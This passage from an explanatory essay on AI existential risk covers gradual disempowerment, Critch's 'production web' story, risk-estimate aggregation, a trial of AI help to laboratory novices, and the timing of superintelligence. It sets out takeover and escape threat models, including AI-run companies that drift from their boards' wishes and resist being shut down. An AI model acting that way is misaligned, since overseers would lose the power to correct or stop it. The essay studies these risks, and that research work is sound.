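Developers could therefore make every AI system reliable by itself and still leave a dangerous combination in place, though none of this shows that an accident of this kind could end civilization.

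### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without an attack or a collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need people to do the work, so they harm themselves if they neglect people too badly. If AI does the work instead, that protection disappears, and voting and consumer choice may lose much of their influence as well.

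Companies replace workers with AI because their rivals are doing so. People who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so companies gain less by making what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to live.

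Governments could change in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It would have less reason to if its revenue came from AI companies instead, much like some countries that depend on oil. With AI, it would also need fewer soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders.

Ideas that kept people from working or raising children tended to die out, because the groups that held them did badly. AI systems could produce and spread such ideas without depending on human workers, so this limit on culture would be weaker.

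Each of these changes makes the others harder to correct. When people lose economic influence, they can vote for a government that will tax companies and support the unemployed. That is less likely to work if the companies' wealth also shapes politics and AI produces most of the news. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody meant them harm.

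This resembles what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk, and someone who treats structure as a category could classify it that way. But the label would not explain why the process keeps going.

### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tries to explain such catastrophes using the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

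In his main story, about a "production web", companies begin to use AI software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other and sell people plentiful cheap goods. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time people are sure of the danger, they depend too much on the companies to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

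Critch then varies who does what. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, instead of the companies abandoning the banks. Some countries in that version relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time, because competition works as a *control loop*, a mechanism that returns a process to its course after a disturbance. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, says that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than particular firms' choices.

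Critch also counts building a tightly coupled system as a process of this kind, because people often fix the problems of tight coupling by adding more of it. As remedies, he recommends giving every AI system strong preferences against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

The different versions make the idea clear, but Critch wrote them all with the same ending, so they are not evidence that the process is robust. Showing that it is robust would require finding out how strong the pressure is and what it takes to stop it.

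### Would aligned AI systems warn people?

Several commenters on Critch's story thought the AI systems in it were simply misaligned. They asked why an AI that served its company's shareholders would let them run out of oxygen, when it could explain the danger to the board and help negotiate an agreement with other companies.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, makes the same objection at greater length. People who lost their wages would still own companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned, so they need not lose all income. Most of the wealth might go to a few owners, but that would concentrate power among humans rather than disempower everyone. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and these leaders are few enough that they could probably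 agree to stop. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

One reply is that this expects too much of alignment. An AI system can do exactly what a company or ministry wants, but the institution's aims may differ from those of the people in it. Critch imagines a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to explain what it wants. Rival companies drop such meetings to save time, so the board tells its AI to carry on without meetings too. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. The commenters would call the result misalignment, because the system drifts from what the board wants, while Critch would call it a bargaining failure among boards that all wish the others would slow down.

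This is partly a dispute about words and partly a factual question about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. Suppose two companies start out equal and grow in proportion to the share of income they reinvest. The first reinvests 99 per cent. The second reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, so it still has 41 per cent of their combined wealth. But if waiting for human decisions also cuts the second company's growth rate to half the first's, it will have grown only 100-fold by then and will have about 1 per cent.

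The commenters think the real cost is small, as in the first case. Critch thinks it could be large enough to matter early on, when companies and countries are competing to adopt AI. Nobody has measured this cost for companies run mostly by AI, but it should become possible to do so by comparing firms that keep people in charge of decisions with firms that don't.

People may also choose not to hear warnings. The critic tries to build the strongest version of this argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several countries. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies sell those. Truthful AI is available throughout, and some people pay for it, but it makes little difference because these people are also more reluctant to use AI and start fewer companies, so their share of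 the world's wealth shrinks.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that AI that is corrigible in a strong enough sense would solve the problem, because people could always change course. But if only the boards could correct it, and each board feared its rivals, the boards might let it continue as before.

### Could people reverse it?

A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual loss of influence should be visible as it happens. The critic therefore thinks much of the work can wait until people understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help them.

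Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also doubts that societies would slide into catastrophe without resisting. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out protests, political movements and organized refusal, which could slow or reverse the process.

This criticism is only partly fair to Kasirzadeh. Her account allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance, though in her example governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička also allows that reactions can do harm. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

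The main objection to the hope that people could reverse the process is that they might lose the means to do so. In the version of Critch's story with automated banks, some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A slow process helps only if people become alarmed before they are that dependent, and cheap goods give them little reason for alarm.

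Even an irreversible loss of influence might not be an existential catastrophe. The critic points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a great improvement. Under relative disempowerment, people might live long and comfortable lives while AI systems controlled almost everything else. Humanity's potential might not be lost if those systems used the rest of the universe's resources well, but the outcome would be an existential catastrophe under the wider definition if they used nearly all of those resources for things of no value.

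### Is it a takeover in the end?

One could also argue that these stories are ordinary AI takeovers with a long lead-up. At the end of Critch's story, people want to stop the automated companies but can't because the companies' facilities are too well defended, which fits the definition of AI takeover. A forecaster could count it as one, provided nobody also counted it under another category.

But the usual defences against takeover might not prevent it. Developers could test each system for hidden aims before releasing it and find none because none existed. The defences might also fail if the story ends with a few rich owners in control. The critic agrees that markets and politics could concentrate power this way without anyone seizing it illegally, so a search for plotters or secret loyalties might find nothing. Kasirzadeh's scenario does not fit under takeover, since nobody is in control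 at the end.

The critics' strongest claim is therefore that the *outcomes* are familiar. It does not follow that work on the familiar causes would prevent them.

### A longer list, or a model of the links?

One response is to add new parts to the list. Chin examines six catastrophic risks, including gradual as well as sudden loss of control, and describes each along seven dimensions. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or many cause it, and whether it follows a linear path. Chin also traces each risk from a hazard to an event and its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death.

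Chin's approach improves on giving each danger a single label, and it suggests where to intervene. But Chin classifies biological weapons as a single-agent risk with a linear path, while in the scenario Kasirzadeh describes, the number of deaths would also depend on whether hospitals had power and whether people believed official advice. A more detailed description of the pathogen's path would still miss much of the danger if it treated conditions like these as fixed.

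The blackout example has the same problem. A forecaster could add a fourth item called "interactions" to account for the missing 11.2 percentage points, but could not estimate it without working out how the three systems back each other up. Estimating the total probability therefore requires modeling at least the strongest links between the systems.

Modelling every link between harms is impractical, since the AI Risk Repository's 24 kinds of harm form 276 pairs, before counting groups of three. For risks that don't follow a linear path, Chin recommends Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid. They map who or what controls each part of the system and what information returns to the controller, then ask when an instruction would be dangerous even if every part carried it out correctly. In the invented power grid example, the analysis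 could reveal that neither operator knew how the other's system would respond to a disconnection.

Mapping a whole society is much harder because people change their behaviour in response to events and forecasts. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations, and separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do to watch for system-wide risk. She acknowledges that the simulations would be difficult to validate and that nobody yet knows which early signs would show that a collapse was near.

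People can start reducing the danger without a full model. If AI has weakened all three systems in the blackout example, restoring any one of them lowers the chance of collapse from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent. If the other two are healthy, the same repair lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. Specialists could repair one system without studying the other two closely, but they would need to know roughly what condition the others were in to judge how much the repair would reduce the risk.

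## How are the risks from AI tied to other existential risks?

A society that AI had weakened would also be less able to survive a pandemic or a nuclear war. Forecasters usually estimate these risks separately from the risk from AI. In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all risks, including natural and unforeseen ones, was about 1 in 6.

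### What do the estimates measure?

Aird (2020) collected Ord's figures and many others in a database. Few of the forecasters had estimated the same thing, because some counted only extinction, others counted any existential catastrophe, and their time spans differed. The table compares Ord's figures with the median answers of two groups, the participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and the 89 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the tournament.

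| Forecaster | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | All risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |

The superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is forty times Ord's, but both could be right, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity might lead to permanent ruin only one time in forty. The figures for AI are harder to reconcile, because Ord gave a higher probability than the superforecasters did to what would usually be a worse outcome. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count as an existential catastrophe but not as a catastrophe in the tournament, which could explain part of the gap. The rest is disagreement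 about AI, and the tournament's own experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent.

Later events have not shown whether the experts or the superforecasters are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Even if one group had clearly done better, its forecasts for 2100 might not be reliable. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that Ord's numbers rest on his own judgement and that of experts.

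Ord said that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimates also assume that people will take serious steps against the dangers, and he thought the total would be about twice as high if they did not. He gave no new probabilities in his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, but he judged that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book. His reasons were that Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and a major donor had stopped paying for work on arms control.

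*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord does not say exactly what he means by "unaligned AI", so it is also unclear how much of the danger from AI his 10 per cent covers. He mostly discusses systems that seize control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future. If the figure excludes them, the total risk from AI is higher than 10 per cent. Some of it may fall under "other anthropogenic risks", to which he gave 1 in 50. That category includes dystopias, and a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power would be one.

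### Adding up the risks

Suppose three dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity this century. The total risk depends on how they are related.

| Relation between the dangers | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 0.1 | 10% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 27.1% |
| No two can occur together | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 30% |

Ord recommends trying all three assumptions to see whether they change a decision. He expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, which would put the total between 10 and 27.1 per cent.

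One catastrophe can also pre-empt another. Suppose that an AI takeover in the 2030s, a pandemic in the 2050s and a nuclear war in the 2070s each have an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone still alive. The takeover then ends humanity in 10 per cent of possible futures, the pandemic in 9 per cent (a tenth of the remaining 90) and the war in 8.1 per cent. If the war came first, it would end humanity in 10 per cent of them, although it would be no more dangerous.

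An estimate of "10 per cent" can therefore mean either the chance that a danger *will* be the one to end humanity or the chance that it *would* do so if nothing else did first. Forecasters can add estimates of the first kind, so 10, 9 and 8.1 per cent make a total risk of 27.1 per cent. Adding the three corresponding estimates of the second kind, each 10 per cent, gives 30 per cent, which is too high.

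How the risks combine makes little difference to Ord's total. His separate estimates add up to about 19 per cent, treating them as independent gives 17.8 per cent, and the total he stated was about 17 per cent. These differences are small compared with his uncertainty about AI alone. He allows for that estimate being off by a factor of three, so the risk could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent. How the risks combine would matter more if they were larger, or if the list counted the same catastrophe twice.

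### One pandemic, two categories

A pandemic that someone engineers with help from AI could easily appear twice on a list of existential risks, because a biologist would call it an engineered pandemic and an AI specialist would call it misuse.

Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, other engineered pandemics have a 2 per cent chance, and everything else involving AI has a 9 per cent chance. Assume for simplicity that only one of these can happen, so the total risk is 12 per cent. If a pandemic specialist and an AI specialist both count the AI-assisted pandemic, they report 3 and 10 per cent, which add up to 13. If each leaves it for the other to count, their estimates add up to 11.

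The overlap between risks from AI and other existential risks could be large. Ord expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism by letting more people learn how to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Very few people want to do this, but as more people gain the skills, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will want to. For example, if one person in a million were willing, a group of 30,000 capable people would have about a 3 per cent chance of including someone willing, and a group of 300,000 would have about a 26 per cent chance.

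In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching teams of experts on a virology problem-solving test. Taken at face value, AI would account for four-fifths of the higher figure, yet all of it could be classified as biological risk. But an epidemic of this size would be far from existential. COVID-19 killed many millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

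### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

By 2025, AI models outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but test scores don't show how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of that help with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease.

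Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that this result doesn't show AI is useless to beginners. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would succeed with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

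The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew the cells, against 55 per cent in the other group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

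The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately, so even those who succeeded had not shown they could carry out a whole project alone. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models were from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

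Developers have since reported more worrying abilities. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that meant harm. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its finding concerns well-resourced groups, so it is compatible with the trial's result for beginners. A similar trial with 2026 models would show whether beginners now get more help too.

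### Direct cause, aggravator or risk factor

Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* offers a way to keep track of such overlaps by asking what part AI plays in a catastrophe. AI is the direct cause if misaligned systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. It aggravates another existential risk if it makes pathogens easier to design, makes nuclear war more likely by exposing hidden launch sites, or helps a small group to rule the world through surveillance. It can also worsen a *risk factor*, a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Clarke's examples are international conflict and the spread of unreliable information, which make it harder for people to cooperate against any danger. (Clarke lists threats between powerful AI systems, such as threats to create suffering digital minds, separately.)

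The same kind of event can belong to different groups depending on its outcome. If AI-directed weapons start a war that destroys civilization for good, AI has aggravated an existential risk, but if the war ends and leaves the great powers unable to agree on controls for dangerous pathogens, AI has worsened a risk factor. One commenter wanted to count all dangerous technologies as risk factors. Clarke preferred to keep technologies that could end humanity by themselves separate from risk factors, but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy.

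Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, draw a related distinction between direct and indirect risks. A direct risk must be able to reach everyone, as a deadly toxin spread through the whole atmosphere would. Nuclear explosions pose an indirect risk because they probably would not kill everyone, but could make so much land uninhabitable that the survivors slowly died out. Vold and Harris think AI is more likely to cause extinction indirectly.

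One way to limit a discussion of AI risk is to include only catastrophes that would not happen without AI. This is a sensible test of whether AI matters, but it can't divide a catastrophe between two causes. An AI-assisted pandemic might need both a capable model and modern biotechnology, so that removing either would prevent it. The pandemic could then be counted in full under both AI and biotechnology. To avoid counting it twice, a forecaster could put it under biology, because a pathogen causes the deaths, and treat AI as a reason to raise the estimate of biological risk.

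Other dangers can also make AI more dangerous. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which could raise international tensions and set off an AI race. Ord gave climate change a 0.1 per cent chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. But he guessed that without climate change, total existential risk over a century would be between 0.1 and 1 percentage point lower. If the higher figure is right, most of the existential risk that climate change adds is counted under other dangers, possibly including AI.

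### Risks that grow with waiting

If AI and other dangers affect each other, the date when advanced AI arrives may change the total risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk, and Ord uses the same distinction. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a *state risk* comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, until people can deflect asteroids, each year adds to the chance that one will hit the Earth. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving to a new situation. It depends on how people handle the change, and a longer transition is not necessarily more dangerous.

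State risks are a reason to reach safety quickly. A transition risk might be a reason to wait if people would use the time to prepare, or to act early if conditions were getting worse.

The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. That description fits takeover by the first very powerful systems better than it fits misuse. If people can abuse aligned AI for as long as it exists, as Friederich fears, then a world with such AI has its own state risk.

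### Is it safer to wait a year?

Suppose for now that safe advanced AI would put an end to all other existential risks. Waiting then gives people time to make AI safer, but exposes them to the other risks for longer. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if developers build it now, *a′* the chance if they wait a year, and *b* the chance that something else ends humanity during that year. On survival alone, waiting is better if

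(1 − b) × (1 − a′) > 1 − a.

When the risks are small, this means that a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than roughly b.

Ord's estimates give a rough value for b. His risks other than unaligned AI come to about 8.7 per cent over a century, or 0.09 per cent a year if the total is the same every year. If a year of research reduced the risk from AI from 10 to 9.5 per cent, waiting that year would raise the chance of survival from 90 to 90.4 per cent. If the research reduced the risk only to 9.95 per cent, waiting would slightly lower the chance of survival.

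The same comparison applies to each later year. If each year of work removed a twentieth of the remaining AI risk, it would be best to wait 34 years. The total chance of catastrophe, including the other risks during the wait, would be 4.7 per cent instead of 10 per cent. After that, each year's improvement in AI safety would be too small to make up for the other risks. Nobody knows how quickly research reduces the risk from AI, and a delay without any research would not reduce it at all.

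In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research organization, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a 10 per cent risk, then on Ord's figures the ten-year delay would have to bring that risk below about 9.2 per cent to reduce existential risk overall. The required reduction is small if the plan works as intended, but it would be larger if the delay made war more likely, for example because one country suspected another of breaking the agreement.

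A government may also consider threats to itself that don't threaten humanity as a whole. Suppose it sees a 2 per cent chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, and thinks advanced AI would remove that threat. Waiting a year to reduce AI risk from 10 to 9.5 per cent would then increase its overall risk, so it would rather build the AI now, even if waiting would be safer for everyone else.

The answer also changes if the aim is to keep existing people alive, rather than to preserve humanity. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. If safe AI could have saved them all, their deaths would outweigh the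 benefit of a year's delay that cut AI risk from 10 to 9.5 per cent. Bostrom uses much more detailed models than this and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this support for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left for future work the question of which timing would minimize existential risk.

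### Would safe AI make other dangers smaller?

The case for hurrying assumes that safe AI would end the other risks. If it left them unchanged, people would face the same yearly danger from pandemics and nuclear war whether or not they had built it. Waiting would then not lower the chance of survival, and any reduction in AI risk would make it worthwhile. If AI made the other dangers worse, waiting could be safer even if the delay did nothing to improve AI itself. So b should include only the part of the other risks that AI would remove.

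There are reasons to expect AI to reduce other existential risks. AI systems could help scientists develop vaccines faster, detect new diseases earlier and find ways for rival governments to check that both are keeping an agreement. But Clarke's examples show how the same technology could make pathogens easier to build and nuclear deterrence less stable. Alignment doesn't determine which effect is larger, since an obedient system could be used for either purpose. A single very powerful system might be able to suppress most other dangers, but it would create a risk of permanent dictatorship.

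People also disagree about how dangerous it is to wait without advanced AI. Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that the state risks were low compared with the transition risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on the book, raises a reason for doubt: the *Great Filter*, which is whatever explains why we see no alien civilizations spreading through space. If most civilizations destroy themselves before they can spread, misaligned AI is a poor explanation, since the AI could spread through space in their place. Some other danger would then be more common than it seems, and waiting would be riskier. But the explanation may lie in our past, for instance if life rarely begins, and then we can infer little about the dangers ahead from the absence of visible aliens.

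People can also reduce the other risks without advanced AI. Ord recommends sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients or waste water, which could reveal an unknown pathogen. He also recommends cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These measures would work against many diseases, including engineered ones, and he thinks research on them would not help attackers. If these and other precautions halved the yearly risk from everything except AI, delaying advanced AI by another year would need to improve AI safety only about half as much to be justified.

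## How should effort be divided among the parts?

Cleaner indoor air would protect people from many diseases, but the same money could pay for alignment research or for talks between rival governments. A breakdown of existential risk can help people choose among these if it shows how much improving each part would improve the future as a whole. This is simple to calculate as long as improving one part doesn't change the others.

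### Where is a percentage point worth most?

Suppose a good long-term future requires humanity to avoid an AI takeover, avoid a catastrophe through misuse, and then use its power well. Let t be the chance of avoiding takeover and m the chance of avoiding misuse if there is no takeover. Let v be the average value of the future if both succeed, on a scale where 1 is about the best future humanity could reach. The expected value of the future is then

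V = t × m × v.

If t is 0.8, m is 0.9 and v is 0.3, their product V is 0.216. Raising one factor by d raises V by d times the product of the other two. That product is largest when the factor being raised is the smallest of the three, so the same absolute improvement raises V most when it is made to the smallest factor.

| Change | New total | Old total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding takeover: 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.243 | 1.125 |
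| Avoiding misuse: 0.9 to 1 | 0.240 | 1.11 |
| Value given success: 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.288 | 1.33 |

The weakest factor should not necessarily get most of the money, because a percentage point may cost far more on one factor than on another. Here a point on value is worth about 2.7 points on takeover, so if the same budget would buy either one point on value or three on takeover, it should go to takeover. Money is best divided so that the last dollar spent on each factor raises it by the same percentage of its current level.

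Because the total is a product, raising t from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.125 whatever the values of m and v. In this limited sense, people can compare two parts without studying the third. Someone choosing between work on takeover and work on value, for example, doesn't need to know how likely misuse is.

For layers of protection, the advice to improve the weakest factor is reversed, because the factors are chances of failure. Suppose a danger gets past prevention 50 per cent of the time, then past response 10 per cent of the time, and then past resilience 2 per cent of the time, so that it gets past all three 0.1 per cent of the time. Cutting resilience's failure rate by one percentage point halves the total risk, while cutting prevention's by one point lowers it by only a fiftieth. A one-point cut therefore reduces risk most in the layer that is already strongest, though it may also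 be hardest to achieve there.

The EA Forum entry *Defense in depth* notes that halving the failure rate of any layer halves the total risk, however large or small that rate was. If doubling any layer's budget cut its failure rate by a fifth, the best plan would be to spend equally on prevention, response and resilience. Starting from that equal split, moving half the response and resilience budgets into prevention would raise the total risk by a quarter. This supports Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' view that all three layers matter, although in practice extra funding probably wouldn't reduce every layer's failure rate equally.

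### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025) applies this reasoning most fully in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with others. He divides the expected value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that nothing this century guarantees a future of almost no value. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

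His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F. Multiplied together, they make the future worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing all risk to survival.

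The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives several cases.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Value of one point on F, compared with one on S | Value of solving all of F, compared with all of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
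| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios in the last column and put the figure at roughly 100.

This result depends partly on where they draw the line between the two factors. They count a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. An AI takeover that left 2 per cent of the possible value would therefore lower F rather than S. They acknowledge that this division can be unintuitive, since it puts some takeovers and coups under S and others under F, but they could not find a better one.

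An invented example shows how much it matters where the line is drawn. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a future worth nothing, a 60 per cent chance of one worth 2 per cent of the best, and a 20 per cent chance of one worth 34 per cent. By MacAskill and Trammell's definition, S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so a point on F is worth eight times as much as a point on S. But losing 98 per cent of what was possible could easily count as a "drastic" loss of humanity's potential. If it does, S falls to 20 per cent, F rises to 34 per cent, and a point on S is worth about 1.6 times as much as a point on F. The possible futures and the available actions are the same in both cases. Someone who uses the wide definition of existential risk might therefore agree with most of MacAskill's practical advice and still say that survival comes first.

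### Which worlds does survival work save?

MacAskill and Trammell give two further reasons to think survival work is worth less than it seems. One is that something else might take humanity's place. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, another intelligent species might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth would remain habitable. They think it more likely than not that such a species would build a civilization. If the chance were 60 per cent, and the successors would do as well as humanity, preventing the pandemic would be worth only 40 per cent as much to the long-term future as it first appeared.

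This argument reduces the value of preventing some catastrophes more than others. An AI that took over and spread through space might leave no room for successors, so the argument gives a reason to prioritise preventing AI takeover over preventing pandemics. It doesn't apply if the main goal is to protect people alive today.

The other reason is that the worlds at greatest risk may also be the least likely to flourish. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and nobody knows which. If it is well run, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2 per cent and F is 19 per cent. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 per cent and F is 1 per cent. The average risk is then 20 per cent and the average F is 10 per cent.

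Of every 40 catastrophes, 38 occur in badly run worlds. So if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run. The expected F of the future they saved is only 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it would have been worth if that future had the average F.

Whether this discount applies depends on how a programme reduces risk. If it stops one in twenty catastrophes, the full discount applies, because most of the catastrophes it prevents would have happened in the badly run world. If it cuts the risk by one percentage point in both worlds, it keeps its original value, because half of its benefit goes to the world with better prospects. Deflecting asteroids may be closer to the second kind, since bad government doesn't make asteroids more common.

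MacAskill and Trammell also mention an opposing argument. If a small amount of computing power can support very capable AI, the risk of takeover may be high, but the same resources could also produce far more value. The most dangerous worlds would then also have the most potential value. They find this argument less convincing because both links are uncertain.

### Can anyone improve the far future now?

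Large stakes alone do not make a problem worth funding. MacAskill and Trammell also consider its *neglectedness* (how few resources it already receives) and its *tractability* (how much progress extra resources would bring).

They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people want to stay alive, so they have a reason to pay for safety once they believe a danger is real. The US government values preventing one death at about 10 million dollars. By that standard, removing a 0.1 per cent chance that every American dies would be worth more than a trillion dollars. No comparable group of people would pay for the best use of distant star systems. But part of a familiar problem can still be neglected. Many people work against dictatorship, but very few work on preventing coups carried out with AI.

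MacAskill and Trammell also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, for several reasons. A single company can pay for alignment research, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment, but rules about space or the rights of AI systems usually need agreement between governments. People may also oppose changes that would leave them worse off. Some issues will arise only after AI has transformed the economy, by which time early work may be irrelevant and AI systems can do much of the research. New fields also take years to mature. In August 2025, they thought work on flourishing looked more worthwhile if AGI was at least three years away.

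They still doubt that problems differ as much in tractability as in scale. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves a tenth of a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. Few problems that seem solvable are likely to be much less tractable than that. They also point out that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade earlier, when almost no organizations worked on it, and that they were sceptical themselves. Early research and new organizations then made progress possible. This is encouraging, but it is one success, and people more easily forget the fields that never became tractable.

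On these guesses, neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, flourishing would then keep its hundredfold advantage in scale, or between tenfold and a thousandfold across the ranges given. But MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing is roughly comparable in priority to work on survival. He names tractability as the main reason he isn't confident that flourishing deserves more. His caution seems right, because nobody has measured any of these numbers.

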